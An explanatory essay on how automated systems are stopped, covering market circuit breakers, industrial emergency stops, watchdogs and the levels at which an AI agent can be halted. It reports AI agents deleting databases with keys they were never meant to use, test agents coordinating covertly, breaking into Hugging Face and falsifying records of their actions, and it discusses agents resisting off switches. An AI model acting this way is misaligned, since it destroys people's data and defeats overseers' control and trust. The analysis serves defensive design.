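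Other pauses made things worse, because a pause that protects one firm can harm the market when many firms pause at once. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop when prices moved too far, and around 2:45 many of these systems stopped together. Each firm then had to work out whether the prices were real and whether it could afford to continue. A significant number withdrew, and for some shares almost no buyers remained. Orders to sell at any price then met placeholder bids, which firms post only to satisfy a rule that they always quote a price. Some shares changed hands for a penny, and others for as much as $100,000. That evening, the exchanges agreed to cancel over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from their levels minutes earlier.

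### What finance requires

Financial regulators now rely on several kinds of stop, which act at different points between a trading program and the market.

Market-wide circuit breakers halt all trading in shares. A 2022 SEC release traces them to 1988, after the crash of October 1987. None of them tripped during the flash crash of 6 May 2010, because the fall was not deep enough. US exchanges now measure how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close. A fall of 7 percent or 13 percent halts trading for fifteen minutes, unless it comes after 3:25 p.m., and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) explains that software checks the index every second and sends out a message when the index crosses a threshold, and the exchanges then halt each of more than 9,000 securities. After the flash crash,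 regulators added breakers for single stocks, which at first paused trading for five minutes if a price moved 10 percent within five minutes.

Pre-trade limits work inside the broker's own systems. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. It requires brokers with direct market access to have controls that can block an order before it reaches an exchange. The controls must cover orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital threshold, and orders that look wrong because of their price or size or because they duplicate earlier ones. Such a check at Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and blocked the 19,000 trades that followed from a single request.

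European rules add "kill functionality". *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, requires an investment firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of its trading venues. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order. Without that record, it would have to stop everything to stop one faulty program. ESMA (2017), the EU's securities regulator, called the function essential when an algorithm misbehaves, but did not require firms to connect all their systems to a single button.

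Exchanges need their own way to cancel a firm's orders. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), an EU rule reproduced in the handbook of the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, requires trading venues to be able to cancel a member's orders when the member asks and is technically unable to cancel them itself. Venues must also be able to cancel orders when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension. This is an out-of-band stop, since it works even if the firm has lost control of its own computers.

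Knight needed to block new orders. Cancelling existing ones would probably not have helped much, because its child orders turned into trades so quickly that few were left to cancel at any moment.

### Do these controls work?

Rule 15c3-5 was already in force when Knight failed. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, but it had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then certified that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC (2013) fined the firm $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule, less than 3 percent of what Knight had already lost. The case shows that a firm can carry out superficial compliance checks for a year without anyone finding that its most dangerous program has no stop mechanism.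 It is not evidence that pre-trade limits fail, because Knight did not have the limits that the rule required.

Circuit breakers halted US stock trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On one of them, the index crossed the 7 percent threshold a second after the market opened. The MWCB Working Group found that the halts worked as intended and appeared to calm the market without causing harm. Prices became less volatile after trading resumed, and every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within fifteen minutes of the end of each halt. The group consisted of the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator, advised by trading firms, so it was judging its own members' system, though the timings are easy to check. But the Chicago Mercantile Exchange had no automatic link to the stock market's halt messages, so it stopped its futures by hand after hearing the announcement on a conference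 call. That took about a minute each time, and about 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime.

The value of the halts is less clear, because people change their behavior when they expect one. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with and without a breaker. Investors who expect a halt want to sell before it starts, because they will be unable to sell during it, whatever the news. Their selling pushes the price closer to the threshold and makes a halt more likely, so still more investors want to sell. Economists call this the "magnet effect". The paper also finds the predicted pattern in E-mini trading from 2013 to 2020. Volatility and trading rose as the market neared the threshold, and volatility rose faster the closer the market came.

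WFE, the exchanges' international trade association, found evidence against a magnet effect when it studied share trading around the March 2020 halts. Traders tended to hold back just before the halts rather than rush to sell, and selling pressure eased afterwards. These findings may be compatible with those of Chen and colleagues, who used seven years of futures data, mostly from days without a halt. WFE studied only four halts, all during a pandemic, which is too few to rule out a magnet effect. The longer record cannot easily separate fear of a halt from fear of whatever was driving prices down.

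The design of a circuit breaker matters a good deal. China introduced one in January 2016 with a threshold of 5 percent. It tripped on two of its first four days, and the authorities soon abolished it (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concluded that the halts failed to stabilize the market, delayed price adjustment and added to volatility. Hui Chen told Vereckey that thresholds should be wider where prices normally move more, and that regulators should look for direct signs that a market has stopped working properly. He saw no obvious signs of that before the March 2020 halts. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows mathematically that a halt that depends on volatility instead of the price level weakens the magnet effect.

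A well-rehearsed halt works reliably, but a badly chosen threshold for triggering it can cause some of the trouble the halt is meant to prevent.

### When an AI agent deletes the data

AI agents have since caused faster accidents than Knight's, although much smaller ones. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a coding agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds and then apologized. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) identifies the company as PocketOS, a startup, and the agent as Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus model. During a routine task, the agent found an access key in the code it was scanning and used it to delete the live database and its backups. Much like Power Peg at Knight, the key gave the system a power that nobody meant it to use but that nobody had removed.

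Unlike the losses in either column of the Knight table, the loss in such a case reaches its full size almost immediately and then stops growing, because there is nothing left to delete. Stopping the agent after ten seconds would not have saved any of PocketOS's data, but nearly all of it would have survived in a backup that the agent could not reach with its key.

In an October 2026 case, an AI agent with access to a production server reportedly erased months of work by deleting the finished edit of an entire TV season a few weeks before its release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). The show was a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*).

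Some deletions take long enough for a stop to help. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, destroyed his work at about 470 files a second. If the account is right, an automatic halt after ten seconds would have saved some 43,000 files.

The frequency of such accidents is hard to estimate. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells protection against this kind of damage, and its count gives little indication of risk without the number of agents that ran without trouble.

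### From one market to many firms

Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told the Future of Life Institute that trading agents are hard to control because they react at unprecedented speed, are easy to copy on a large scale, act independently and adapt to their surroundings. The same applies to AI agents in other businesses, although an agent that reads invoices is far slower than a trading program. Ease of copying may matter most, because thousands of companies can run the same agent and so share the same fault.

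Suppose 10,000 companies use the payments agent described earlier, and a faulty update on a Friday evening makes it treat credit notes as invoices. Each company overpays its suppliers by $500 an hour. By Monday morning, sixty hours later, each has lost $30,000, which a medium-sized firm might not notice until the end of the month. Together they have lost $300 million, about two-thirds of Knight's loss. Suppliers would return much of the money, but some might already have spent it or gone bankrupt. Knight's employees could see the whole position in one account, but here nobody can add up the losses, except perhaps the company that supplies the agent.

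Stock markets also have advantages that most of the economy lacks. Every order passes through an exchange, so a few organisations can stop all trading within moments. They can watch an index for a 7 percent fall, but no comparable measure shows when agents in 10,000 companies start making mistakes. Exchanges can cancel trades by agreement, as they did on the evening of the flash crash, but nobody can cancel the deletion of a database or an email that a supplier has already acted on.

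The closest equivalent to an exchange may be the handful of AI companies whose models most agents depend on. One of them could stop all 10,000 payments agents at once, even if no single firm had noticed its small loss. But it would also have to halt sound agents in firms that might no longer have enough people to do the work by hand. Shutting down many systems at once can cause harm of its own. In the second half of the flash crash, each trading firm that switched off its systems had good reason to, but so many did it together that some of the worst prices of the day followed.

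## How do engineers build a stop that works when it is needed?

An off switch can break like any other equipment, and because it is rarely used, a broken one may go unnoticed until somebody needs it. Engineers who build trains, oil depots, factory robots and spacecraft have several established ways of dealing with this, each of which can fail in a different way.

### Emergency stop buttons

The red button on a factory machine has to meet an international standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015). A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop. The button must work at all times and override everything else the machine is doing, except protective functions such as releasing a trapped person. The machine must stay stopped until someone deliberately resets the button, and the reset must not start it. Recovery software that restarts a halted payments agent from its log would break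 this rule.

Under the standard, nobody should have to consider the consequences before pressing the button, so the designers must work them out beforehand. Nobody had done this for Knight Capital's staff when they had to decide whether to disconnect the router.

The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines three ways for a machine to stop, which the manufacturer Schneider Electric lists in *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?*

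| Category | How the machine stops | What must keep working |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once, and the machine coasts or drops to rest | Only the cut-off |
| 1 | The controls bring the machine to rest, and then the power goes off | The controls, until the machine is still |
| 2 | The controls bring the machine to rest, and the power stays on | The controls, for as long as people rely on the stop |

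According to *Stop Category*, a guide from the sensor maker wenglor, only stop categories 0 and 1 are acceptable when there is danger. In category 2 the motors still have power, so a fault in the controls could set the machine moving again.

The main weakness of an emergency stop button is that someone has to see the danger and press it in time. For this reason, ISO does not accept an emergency stop as a substitute for guards and other safeguards.

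### Halting when power or a signal is lost

A stop that needs electricity or an intact wire will fail whenever the electricity or the wire does. Engineers therefore often design the machine to need a continuous signal to keep running. On a train with air brakes, pressure in a pipe along the train holds the brakes off. If the pipe breaks, the pressure falls and the brakes come on. This design also causes some false stops, because every leak or loose connection halts the machine.

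This design can fail too. In November 2017 a freight train broke in two on a slope in Poland. The front part stopped, but the last three wagons ran away and rolled back and forth between two slopes, passing over six level crossings twice. Rail Business Daily reported that the loss of air had left their brakes ineffective, and that the crew had not carried out a controlled brake test before setting off. In the usual design, falling pressure only triggers the brakes. Air stored on each wagon supplies the force, so even brakes that apply by default fail if that air is lost.

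### Dead-man's switches

A dead-man's switch applies the same principle to the operator. A train driver has to keep holding a pedal or handle, and the brakes come on if the driver lets go.

On 31 January 2003, a passenger train from Sydney overturned near Waterfall, killing the driver and six passengers. It had entered a curve with a 60 km/h limit at about 117 km/h. The official investigation, the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall*, found it highly probable that a medical condition had incapacitated the driver shortly after the train left the station, while the train was under full power. The deadman pedal should then have stopped the train. But the driver weighed about 118 kg, and the weight of a heavy driver's legs could hold the pedal down. Investigators confirmed this with police volunteers of the same build, first in a simulator and then on a moving train.

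An instructor had reported the problem in 1988. The manufacturer could not reproduce it at first, but conceded in 1991 that it was theoretically possible for a driver heavier than 115 kg. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had improved the pedal's safety function since. Routine tests missed the fault because they checked only that pressing the pedal turned on an indicator light. Setting the pedal took about 9 kg of force, but keeping it set took only 4 to 5.5 kg, and nobody had specified a minimum.

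Some drivers disabled the pedal by wedging a flagstick between it and the desk. Investigators found wear marks consistent with this practice in all 29 carriages they sampled, although maintenance workers may have made some of the marks.

Many trains instead have a vigilance control, which applies the brakes unless the driver regularly takes an action that an unconscious person cannot, such as operating a control or acknowledging a warning. A study for the inquiry concluded that such a device would have prevented the Waterfall accident. But many of these devices take a minute or more to give their warnings and apply the brakes, and on other stretches of track a train could overturn sooner. The investigators therefore did not consider vigilance control a completely reliable substitute.

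### Watchdog timers

A watchdog timer is roughly a dead-man's switch for software. It counts down to zero, and the software keeps restarting the count as long as it is working. If the software hangs, the count reaches zero and the timer resets the computer or shuts it down for good.

The Clementine spacecraft had a watchdog timer in 1994, but its engineers left it unused, over the objections of the lead software designer. According to Ganssle's *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems*, the spacecraft's computer locked up, apparently with one or more thrusters firing. The designers had set a time limit on the thrusters, but the limit was part of the software that had hung. Controllers on Earth sent software resets for twenty minutes without effect. A hardware reset finally worked, but by then the spacecraft had almost no fuel left and could not make its planned visit to an asteroid.

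A badly designed watchdog can be as useless as none at all. According to *proper watchdog timer use* (2014), by Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, a common mistake is to let one task set the counter back for the whole program. Every other task can then stop running without triggering a reset. Koopman recommends that every task report in before anything sets the counter back. The countdown also has to be short. If a task should run every 5 milliseconds, an 800-millisecond timer won't run out until the task is 795 milliseconds late.

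The watchdog must also be protected from the software it monitors. Ganssle once saw a crashed program cause its watchdog to reopen the shutter on a radioactive source while a company vice-president had his head in the beam. He advises giving the watchdog its own clock, making it impossible for the software to reprogram it, and assuming that "runaway code runs under the guidance of a malevolent deity".

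Even a good watchdog mainly detects software that has stopped making progress. It probably would not have helped Knight, whose faulty program never hung.

### Separate safety systems

Refineries and chemical plants use a safety instrumented system, which is separate from the equipment that runs the process. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, give the example of a storage tank. The ordinary controls fill the tank, and a second system, with its own level sensor, computer and valve, shuts off the flow if the level gets too high. A fault in the ordinary controls should not affect the second system.

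The Buncefield oil depot in England had two such layers of protection in December 2005. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the regulators' report, describes a gauge that staff could watch and an independent switch meant to stop the filling automatically. The gauge stuck, as it had done repeatedly that autumn, and the switch did not work. Petrol overflowed and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011), the switch needed a padlock to hold its check lever in the working position, but the supplier had not made this clear. A review by IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, adds that maintenance tests had shown the switch working, while operating staff said it didn't.

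The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had two identical control pods for the device meant to cut the drill pipe and seal the well in an emergency. The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that wrong wiring and a battery failure had disabled one pod before the blowout of April 2010. The other pod probably worked, because a different wiring mistake and a different battery failure happened to cancel each other out, according to ISHN's *CSB says another Deepwater Horizon-like accident could occur unless industry makes changes*.

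WorkBoat's *Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer failed due to unrecognized pipe buckling, report says* explains that the companies regularly checked for hidden faults in the parts they needed for daily drilling, but not in the emergency systems. One of the blowout preventer's control pods probably worked, but the preventer still could not seal the well and save the rig because the drill pipe had buckled.

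### The chance of failing on demand

Engineers estimate how often a stop will fail when someone needs it. Consider a single channel, meaning one complete path from a sensor to a valve. It develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate of λ per hour, and a test every T hours finds and repairs them. The chance that the channel is already broken t hours after a test is about λt. This rises from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, so the average is half of that:

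chance of failing on demand ≈ λT/2

Suppose the fault rate λ is 0.00001 per hour, or about one fault in eleven years. With yearly tests, T is 8,760 hours and the channel fails on about 4.4 percent of demands. With monthly tests, the same equipment fails on about 0.37 percent of demands, or about one-twelfth as often.

A second channel helps because either one can stop the machine. If their faults are independent, the chance that both are broken at time t after a test is (λt)². This averages (λT)²/3 between tests, or 0.26 percent with yearly testing. Squaring one channel's average of 4.4 percent gives 0.19 percent, which is too low because both channels are most likely to be broken shortly before a test.

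Real channels are seldom independent. The same bad batch of parts, corrosion or careless technician can disable both. The usual way to include this is to assume that a fraction β of all faults disables both channels at once. The chance of failure is then about:

((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

The second term is the single-channel formula multiplied by β. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) estimated β from about 12,000 maintenance reports at six oil and gas installations. They suggest values from 11 to 20 percent depending on the type of equipment, with 12 percent for emergency shutdown valves. The industry's handbook had assumed 5 to 7 percent.

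| Stop | Chance of failure, tested yearly | Chance of failure, tested monthly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One channel | 4.4% | 0.37% |
| Two independent channels | 0.26% | 0.0018% |
| Two channels with β = 12% | 0.72% | 0.045% |

With yearly tests, a second channel should make the stop seventeen times as reliable, but shared causes reduce this to six times. With monthly tests, they reduce the gain from about two hundred times to eight. A third channel would add little, because a shared fault would usually disable it too. With β at 12 percent, one channel tested monthly is more reliable than two tested yearly. The figures varied widely between the six installations, so a particular plant could be much better or worse.

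The formulas also assume that each test finds every fault, which was not true at Waterfall and apparently not at Buncefield. A fault that the tests cannot detect may remain for the life of the equipment. If tests found none of the faults in this example, the channel would be broken for about a third of its first ten years on average.

A shared cause of failure can be hard to spot in a design. Koopman (2014) argued in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* that Toyota's electronic throttle had one. The accelerator pedal produced two position signals, but both passed through the same input block on the same chip, so one fault there could corrupt both. Koopman had testified for people suing Toyota. The company disputes that its throttle system was flawed, and NASA investigators did not find an electronic cause for the unintended acceleration. Whatever caused the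 crashes, two sensors provide less protection when their signals share a component.

Identical copies of a program are an extreme case of shared-cause failure, since they contain the same bugs and will usually fail on the same input. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work with AI agents, reports that experience with digital controls in nuclear plants points to such bugs as the main shared-cause problem. The established defence is to give the second channel a different design.

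### When stopping is itself dangerous

Most of these methods depend on the machine being safe once it stops. An aircraft in flight cannot stop safely until it lands, so its designers rely on redundancy, such as several engines with separate controls and fuel supplies, to keep it flying after a failure.

A car on a freeway can stop, but not just anywhere. If it loses power in a middle lane, it may come to rest with trucks approaching from behind. Even letting the engine drop to idle could be unsafe, according to car industry guidelines that Koopman cites. A better option is a controlled stop on the shoulder, much like category 1. A car braking gently from 108 km/h, at 2 metres per second squared, takes 15 seconds and 225 metres to stop. The steering, the brakes and at least some of the sensors have to work throughout, so they must survive whatever fault made the stop necessary.

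A humanoid robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its balance, so cutting the power makes it fall. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out that the fall can be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. ISO's *Robotics*, a safety standard for industrial robots that balance this way, was still a committee draft in 2026.

### The Simplex architecture

When a machine cannot simply halt, engineers can transfer control to a more trustworthy controller. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this approach, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. Engineers first used it to test new controllers safely on critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). A complex controller does the work well, but nobody has proved it safe. A simple controller stands by, and a monitor determines when to switch to it.

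The simple controller only has to keep the machine safe or bring it back to safety, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasizes. Engineers can therefore verify it even when the complex controller is a neural network that nobody can fully check. For example, a delivery drone's backup would need to land the drone safely but not deliver the parcel.

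The difficult part is switching controllers early enough. To decide when to switch, the monitor can use reachability analysis, which calculates where the machine could end up in the next moments. Suppose a warehouse robot is moving towards a shelf at 2 metres per second, can speed up or brake at 1 metre per second squared, and is checked every tenth of a second. In the worst case, the neural network accelerates until the next check. The robot would travel about 0.2 metres in that time and then need another 2.2 metres to brake, so the monitor has to switch if the shelf is within about 2.4 metres. If it checked only once a second, it would have to switch at 7 metres, and the robot could hardly work near shelves.

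This calculation needs no information about the neural network, because it assumes the worst the network could do. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) reports that researchers have also extended Simplex to cases where the inner workings of both controllers are unknown. But the monitor needs an accurate model of the robot. On a wet floor that halved its braking, the robot would need about 4.6 metres to stop, and a monitor set to 2.4 metres would act too late.

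Engineers have applied Simplex to aircraft flight control and spacecraft, and several recent papers extend it to learned systems. In *GURU*, AI agents propose actions, a rules engine checks them, and validated software, such as a collision-avoidance program, serves as the backup. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) adapts the idea to AI agents that change a company's cloud systems. A gate holds each proposed change until it passes a collective check. The gate can enforce this procedure strictly, but the judgement that a change is harmless is still probabilistic, and cloud systems have no equation like the one for the robot's braking distance.

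### What carries over to AI agents

A program that can cut off the payments agent's access to the bank should run on separate machines, under an account the agent cannot use. It should count payments from the bank's records, since the agent's own log may contain the same mistakes as its payments. If the company adds a second monitor, it should build it on a different AI model, because β could be far above 12 percent if both used the same one.

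The company could also make the agent stop by default by letting its permission to pay expire every hour unless a check of recent payments renews it. A timer that renewed the permission automatically would repeat the mistake Koopman describes, and a clerk who renewed it without looking would defeat the safeguard much as the drivers did with their flagsticks.

Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues ask how anyone will verify that an AI kill switch has worked. Industrial practice suggests using the switch regularly during normal operation. The company running the payments agent would then check with the bank that transfers had stopped, because a dashboard that reads "stopped" may be no more informative than the indicator light at Waterfall was.

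The company could also build a version of Simplex, with a short backup program that pays only invoices that exactly match an open purchase order and leaves the rest for the clerk. The backup would pay fewer suppliers on time, but it would be much easier to check than the agent. This works because paying invoices is a narrow job. For an agent that writes software, negotiates by email and buys services, nobody can list all the dangerous situations in advance, and no short program could safely take over whatever the agent had started.

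The reliability figures apply less well to AI agents. They are based on faults that occur by accident at a steady rate, whether or not anyone is about to use the stop. If an agent can model its own off switch and act against it, the stop may fail because someone is trying to use it. If the agent can also tell a test from a real emergency, it could pass every test and still resist a real order to stop.

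Ganssle meant his malevolent deity as a figure of speech. Some watchdogs accept a signal only within a narrow window of time, because crashed software is unlikely to get the timing right by chance, but an agent that understood the watchdog could get it right every time. The closest precedent in these cases is the train drivers, who understood the pedal, found it a nuisance and needed only a stick to defeat it.

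## Where can an AI agent be stopped?

People can stop an AI agent at several levels, from the program that runs it to the electricity supply of a data centre. In their November 2026 analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Feldgoise and colleagues ask who the "intervention owner" is at each level, meaning whoever has technical control of the switch. The intervention owner may not be the technology's developer or owner. Anyone ordering a shutdown needs to know how to reach the intervention owners and which switch would halt the incident with the least disruption.

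The table applies this to the payments agent. The times are rough and start when someone has already decided to act.

| Level | Who can act | How soon payments stop | What else stops | What may continue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent program | The company, or the firm that hosts the agent | Seconds | Very little | Scheduled transfers, or a restarted copy |
| Bank login | The company or the bank | Seconds, or when a temporary pass expires | Other programs with the same login | Emails to suppliers |
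| Hosted model | The AI company | Seconds for one account, longer for a whole model | One customer's agents, or everyone's | A harness that switches to another model |
| Network | The company, its cloud provider or its internet provider | Seconds to minutes | Other programs on the same connection | Queued payments, once the connection returns |
| Chips | The data centre operator | Seconds, if the operator disconnects them | Other customers' work on those chips | Copies of the model on other chips |
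| Data centre | The operator, or the power company | Minutes, or days if generators take over | Every customer in the building | Copies in other buildings |

The measures in the lower rows disrupt more systems, but they don't necessarily stop the agent more completely. Closing a data centre interrupts hundreds of customers, yet the payments agent may be running again from another building within minutes. Cancelling the agent's bank login stops every new payment and affects no other program.

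### Why a typed "stop" is only a request

Most people would first try telling the agent to stop, a method not listed in the table. The harness normally adds a typed message to the text that the model reads at its next turn. The message works only if the harness reaches that turn and the message is not lost when software condenses a long history. The model must then apply the message to the task in progress and make no more tool requests. If any of these steps fails, the payments continue. The model may reply that it has stopped while a transfer it requested just before is still going through.

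Summer Yue of Meta typed several such requests in February 2026 while her agent deleted her emails. The agent stopped only when she ended the program on its host computer, which Krueger (2026), in *Rogue AI is already here*, calls the digital equivalent of pulling the plug. Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who campaigns for a global halt to advanced AI development, sees the case as part of a pattern of AI systems going rogue. He notes that the agent later admitted to violating her instruction not to act without approval. That admission is weak evidence of defiance, because a language model that reads a record of deletions beside an instruction forbidding them will usually agree that they conflict, whatever caused the deletions.

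A "stop" button may have the same weakness as a typed message. Some buttons end the harness's cycle directly, which is an out-of-band stop, while others only send the model a message. A company can test its button in a test account by temporarily replacing the model with a short script that always requests another payment, then pressing the button. If the requests continue, the button depends on the model's cooperation. The 2025 AI Agent Index found a documented way to pause or stop twenty of its thirty agents, but the existence of a documented stop doesn't establish which kind of button a product has.

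### Programs and passwords

The narrowest way to stop an agent is to end its program and switch off any recovery software that would restart it. This is easy if the company using the agent runs it on its own server. If a software firm hosts the agent, the company has only the controls that the firm offers, and on some business platforms the only option is to stop all the company's agents at once.

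Cancelling an agent's credentials, meaning its passwords, keys and temporary passes, works even if the program keeps running. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that does this. An operator can halt one request, one session, one agent or an entire company account, and the product blocks the credentials the agent needs. According to the company, "The kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it."

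That is plausible for credentials the product knows about, but an agent may have others, such as the forgotten key that let a coding agent delete PocketOS's database. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) arranges the ways to stop an out-of-control AI system on a ladder of six rungs, from monitoring to cutting off the electricity grid. It puts cancelling credentials on the second rung and says this might fail if the agent holds passwords or accounts that no human knows about.

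Cancelling an agent's access can also take time to work. Many services check a password once and then issue a temporary pass. If the bank doesn't check each pass against a list of cancelled ones, the payments agent can keep making payments until its current pass expires.

### Turning off the model

An AI company can close one customer's account without affecting the others. Turning off a whole model is much more disruptive. Konig's *The Wrong Lever* reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce gave Anthropic ninety minutes to cut off two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone who was not a US national, including Anthropic's own non-US employees. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality at scale, so the order in effect shut both models down worldwide (Small Wars Journal, 2026). They stayed off until the government lifted the order on 30 June.

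A central switch can evidently stop a widely used model within hours. In this case, though, the company holding the switch lacked the information to apply it narrowly. A payments agent that depended on one of those models would have made no payments for more than two weeks. If its harness could switch to another company's model, it would have continued almost without interruption. Switching models is useful when a supplier has an outage, but it makes turning off a model an unreliable way to stop a particular agent.

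### Networks and chips

A network block can cut off a single internet address or a great many at once. For the payments agent, the company could block the connection between the harness and the bank. The agent might then queue its payments and send them all when the connection returned, so someone would have to empty the queue before then. The block also has to cover every route, including indirect ones through other programs that can reach the internet.

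Chips are a poor place to stop one agent. AI companies run many copies of a popular model, so if an operator disconnects one chip, the work moves to others. Most proposals for chip-level switches are instead meant to let someone outside the data centre withhold computing power altogether. Under an "operating licence" scheme from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, data centres would have to renew licence keys periodically to keep their AI chips unlocked. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) describes the scheme and argues against it.

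Chips under such a licence stop by default unless it is renewed, much as a train's brakes come on when air pressure falls. But this could be slow, because refusing a renewal has no effect until the current key expires. If keys lasted thirty days and an emergency came at a random moment, the average wait would be fifteen days. Keys that lasted an hour would stop the chips much sooner, but a fault at the licensing office could also shut down healthy data centres within the hour.

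Related hardware is already common. CNAS (2024) points out that mechanisms built into iPhones prevent people from installing unauthorized apps, and that Google uses one to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. These examples make it credible that a chip could enforce a licence, but they don't help much with identifying one harmful job among the thousands that share a data centre. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches, limits on the connections between chips, and methods of classifying a data centre's work from external measurements. These measurements might distinguish the training of a large model from ordinary use, but they probably wouldn't distinguish a faulty payments agent from any other customer's job.

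### How the Hugging Face break-in ended

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test measured how well models can exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They used a message board they had improvised inside an internal service that supplied them with software packages. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

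The incident is a good test of the levels because people tried several of them. The dates come mostly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | What people did | What continued |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 June | On-call staff traced a security alert to the test and an improvised message board, and advised that stopping the test was not required | The test and the message board |
| 5 July | OpenAI took the compromised package service offline and revoked the agents' credentials | The testing programme, which resumed on 7 July |
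| 13 July | Hugging Face cut off access to its systems | The agents' activity inside OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI stopped the tests, blocked outgoing connections and began rebuilding the affected systems | Other work with the same family of models |
| 23–25 July | OpenAI shut down that work, locked away the weights and stopped all training and use of the main model | One little-used version of a model in the family |
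| 29 July | OpenAI shut down that version too | |

OpenAI began to contain the agents 23 days after the first alert, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents had spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems when Hugging Face cut them off without knowing whose they were. Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators that METR identified, had already stopped early on 12 July, and METR could not find out why.

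OpenAI noticed only on 19 July, when a monitoring tool detected unusual activity on OpenAI's network. Nobody connected this with the break-in at the time, although Hugging Face had announced it three days earlier. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials.

OpenAI had an off switch throughout the test, and the failure was in deciding whether to use it. Its staff could have ended the test on 27 June, when they had already found the message board. The stop on 5 July was reasonable given what people knew then, but it applied to the package service instead of the agents. When testing resumed, new agents found another way to leave messages in the same service and then another way out to the internet. OpenAI had trained these agents during the weeks when an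 earlier message board was in use, which may be why they rebuilt one so quickly.

Since the June test, OpenAI has changed the default when staff are unsure from letting a test continue to pausing it. A severe alert now reaches someone at any hour, and if the people responding cannot establish within thirty minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds to an alert, and tools that can halt every test of a given type across the company.

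OpenAI judges in hindsight that its current monitors, which examine the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But an alert had reached its staff two weeks before the breach, so earlier notice alone might not have been enough. METR found that agents had falsified parts of the records of their own actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. The trials were small, and the falsification was aimed at an automatic scorer rather than at people, but the finding is another reason to check the payments agent against the bank's records.

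### What keeps running after the model stops

On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used them to regain administrator access. The earlier agents did not need to be running for this to happen.

The service accepted any pass with a valid signature, and anyone who had the signing key could make new passes, so cancelling them one by one would not have solved the problem. Stopping an agent in such a case requires replacing the key. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders also removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages.

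Agents can leave work with one another too. The agent that started the main message board passed its research to a successor that acted as coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments, and many of the recipients delegated parts of theirs. In a random sample of thirty agents, METR found that nine had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. Halting the coordinator would have left all nine running. Some agents also set up tripwires that sent information to the message board after they themselves had finished.

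The payments agent could leave similar things behind on a smaller scale. A timer might start it again at midnight. A sub-agent, a second agent it started to handle part of the job, might still be negotiating a discount with a supplier. A copy that a former employee set up months ago might still be on a test server with a working bank login. A company that keeps a list of everything the agent has started and every login it has received can work through the list after a halt. It should keep that list outside the agent's reach.

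### Limiting the damage in advance

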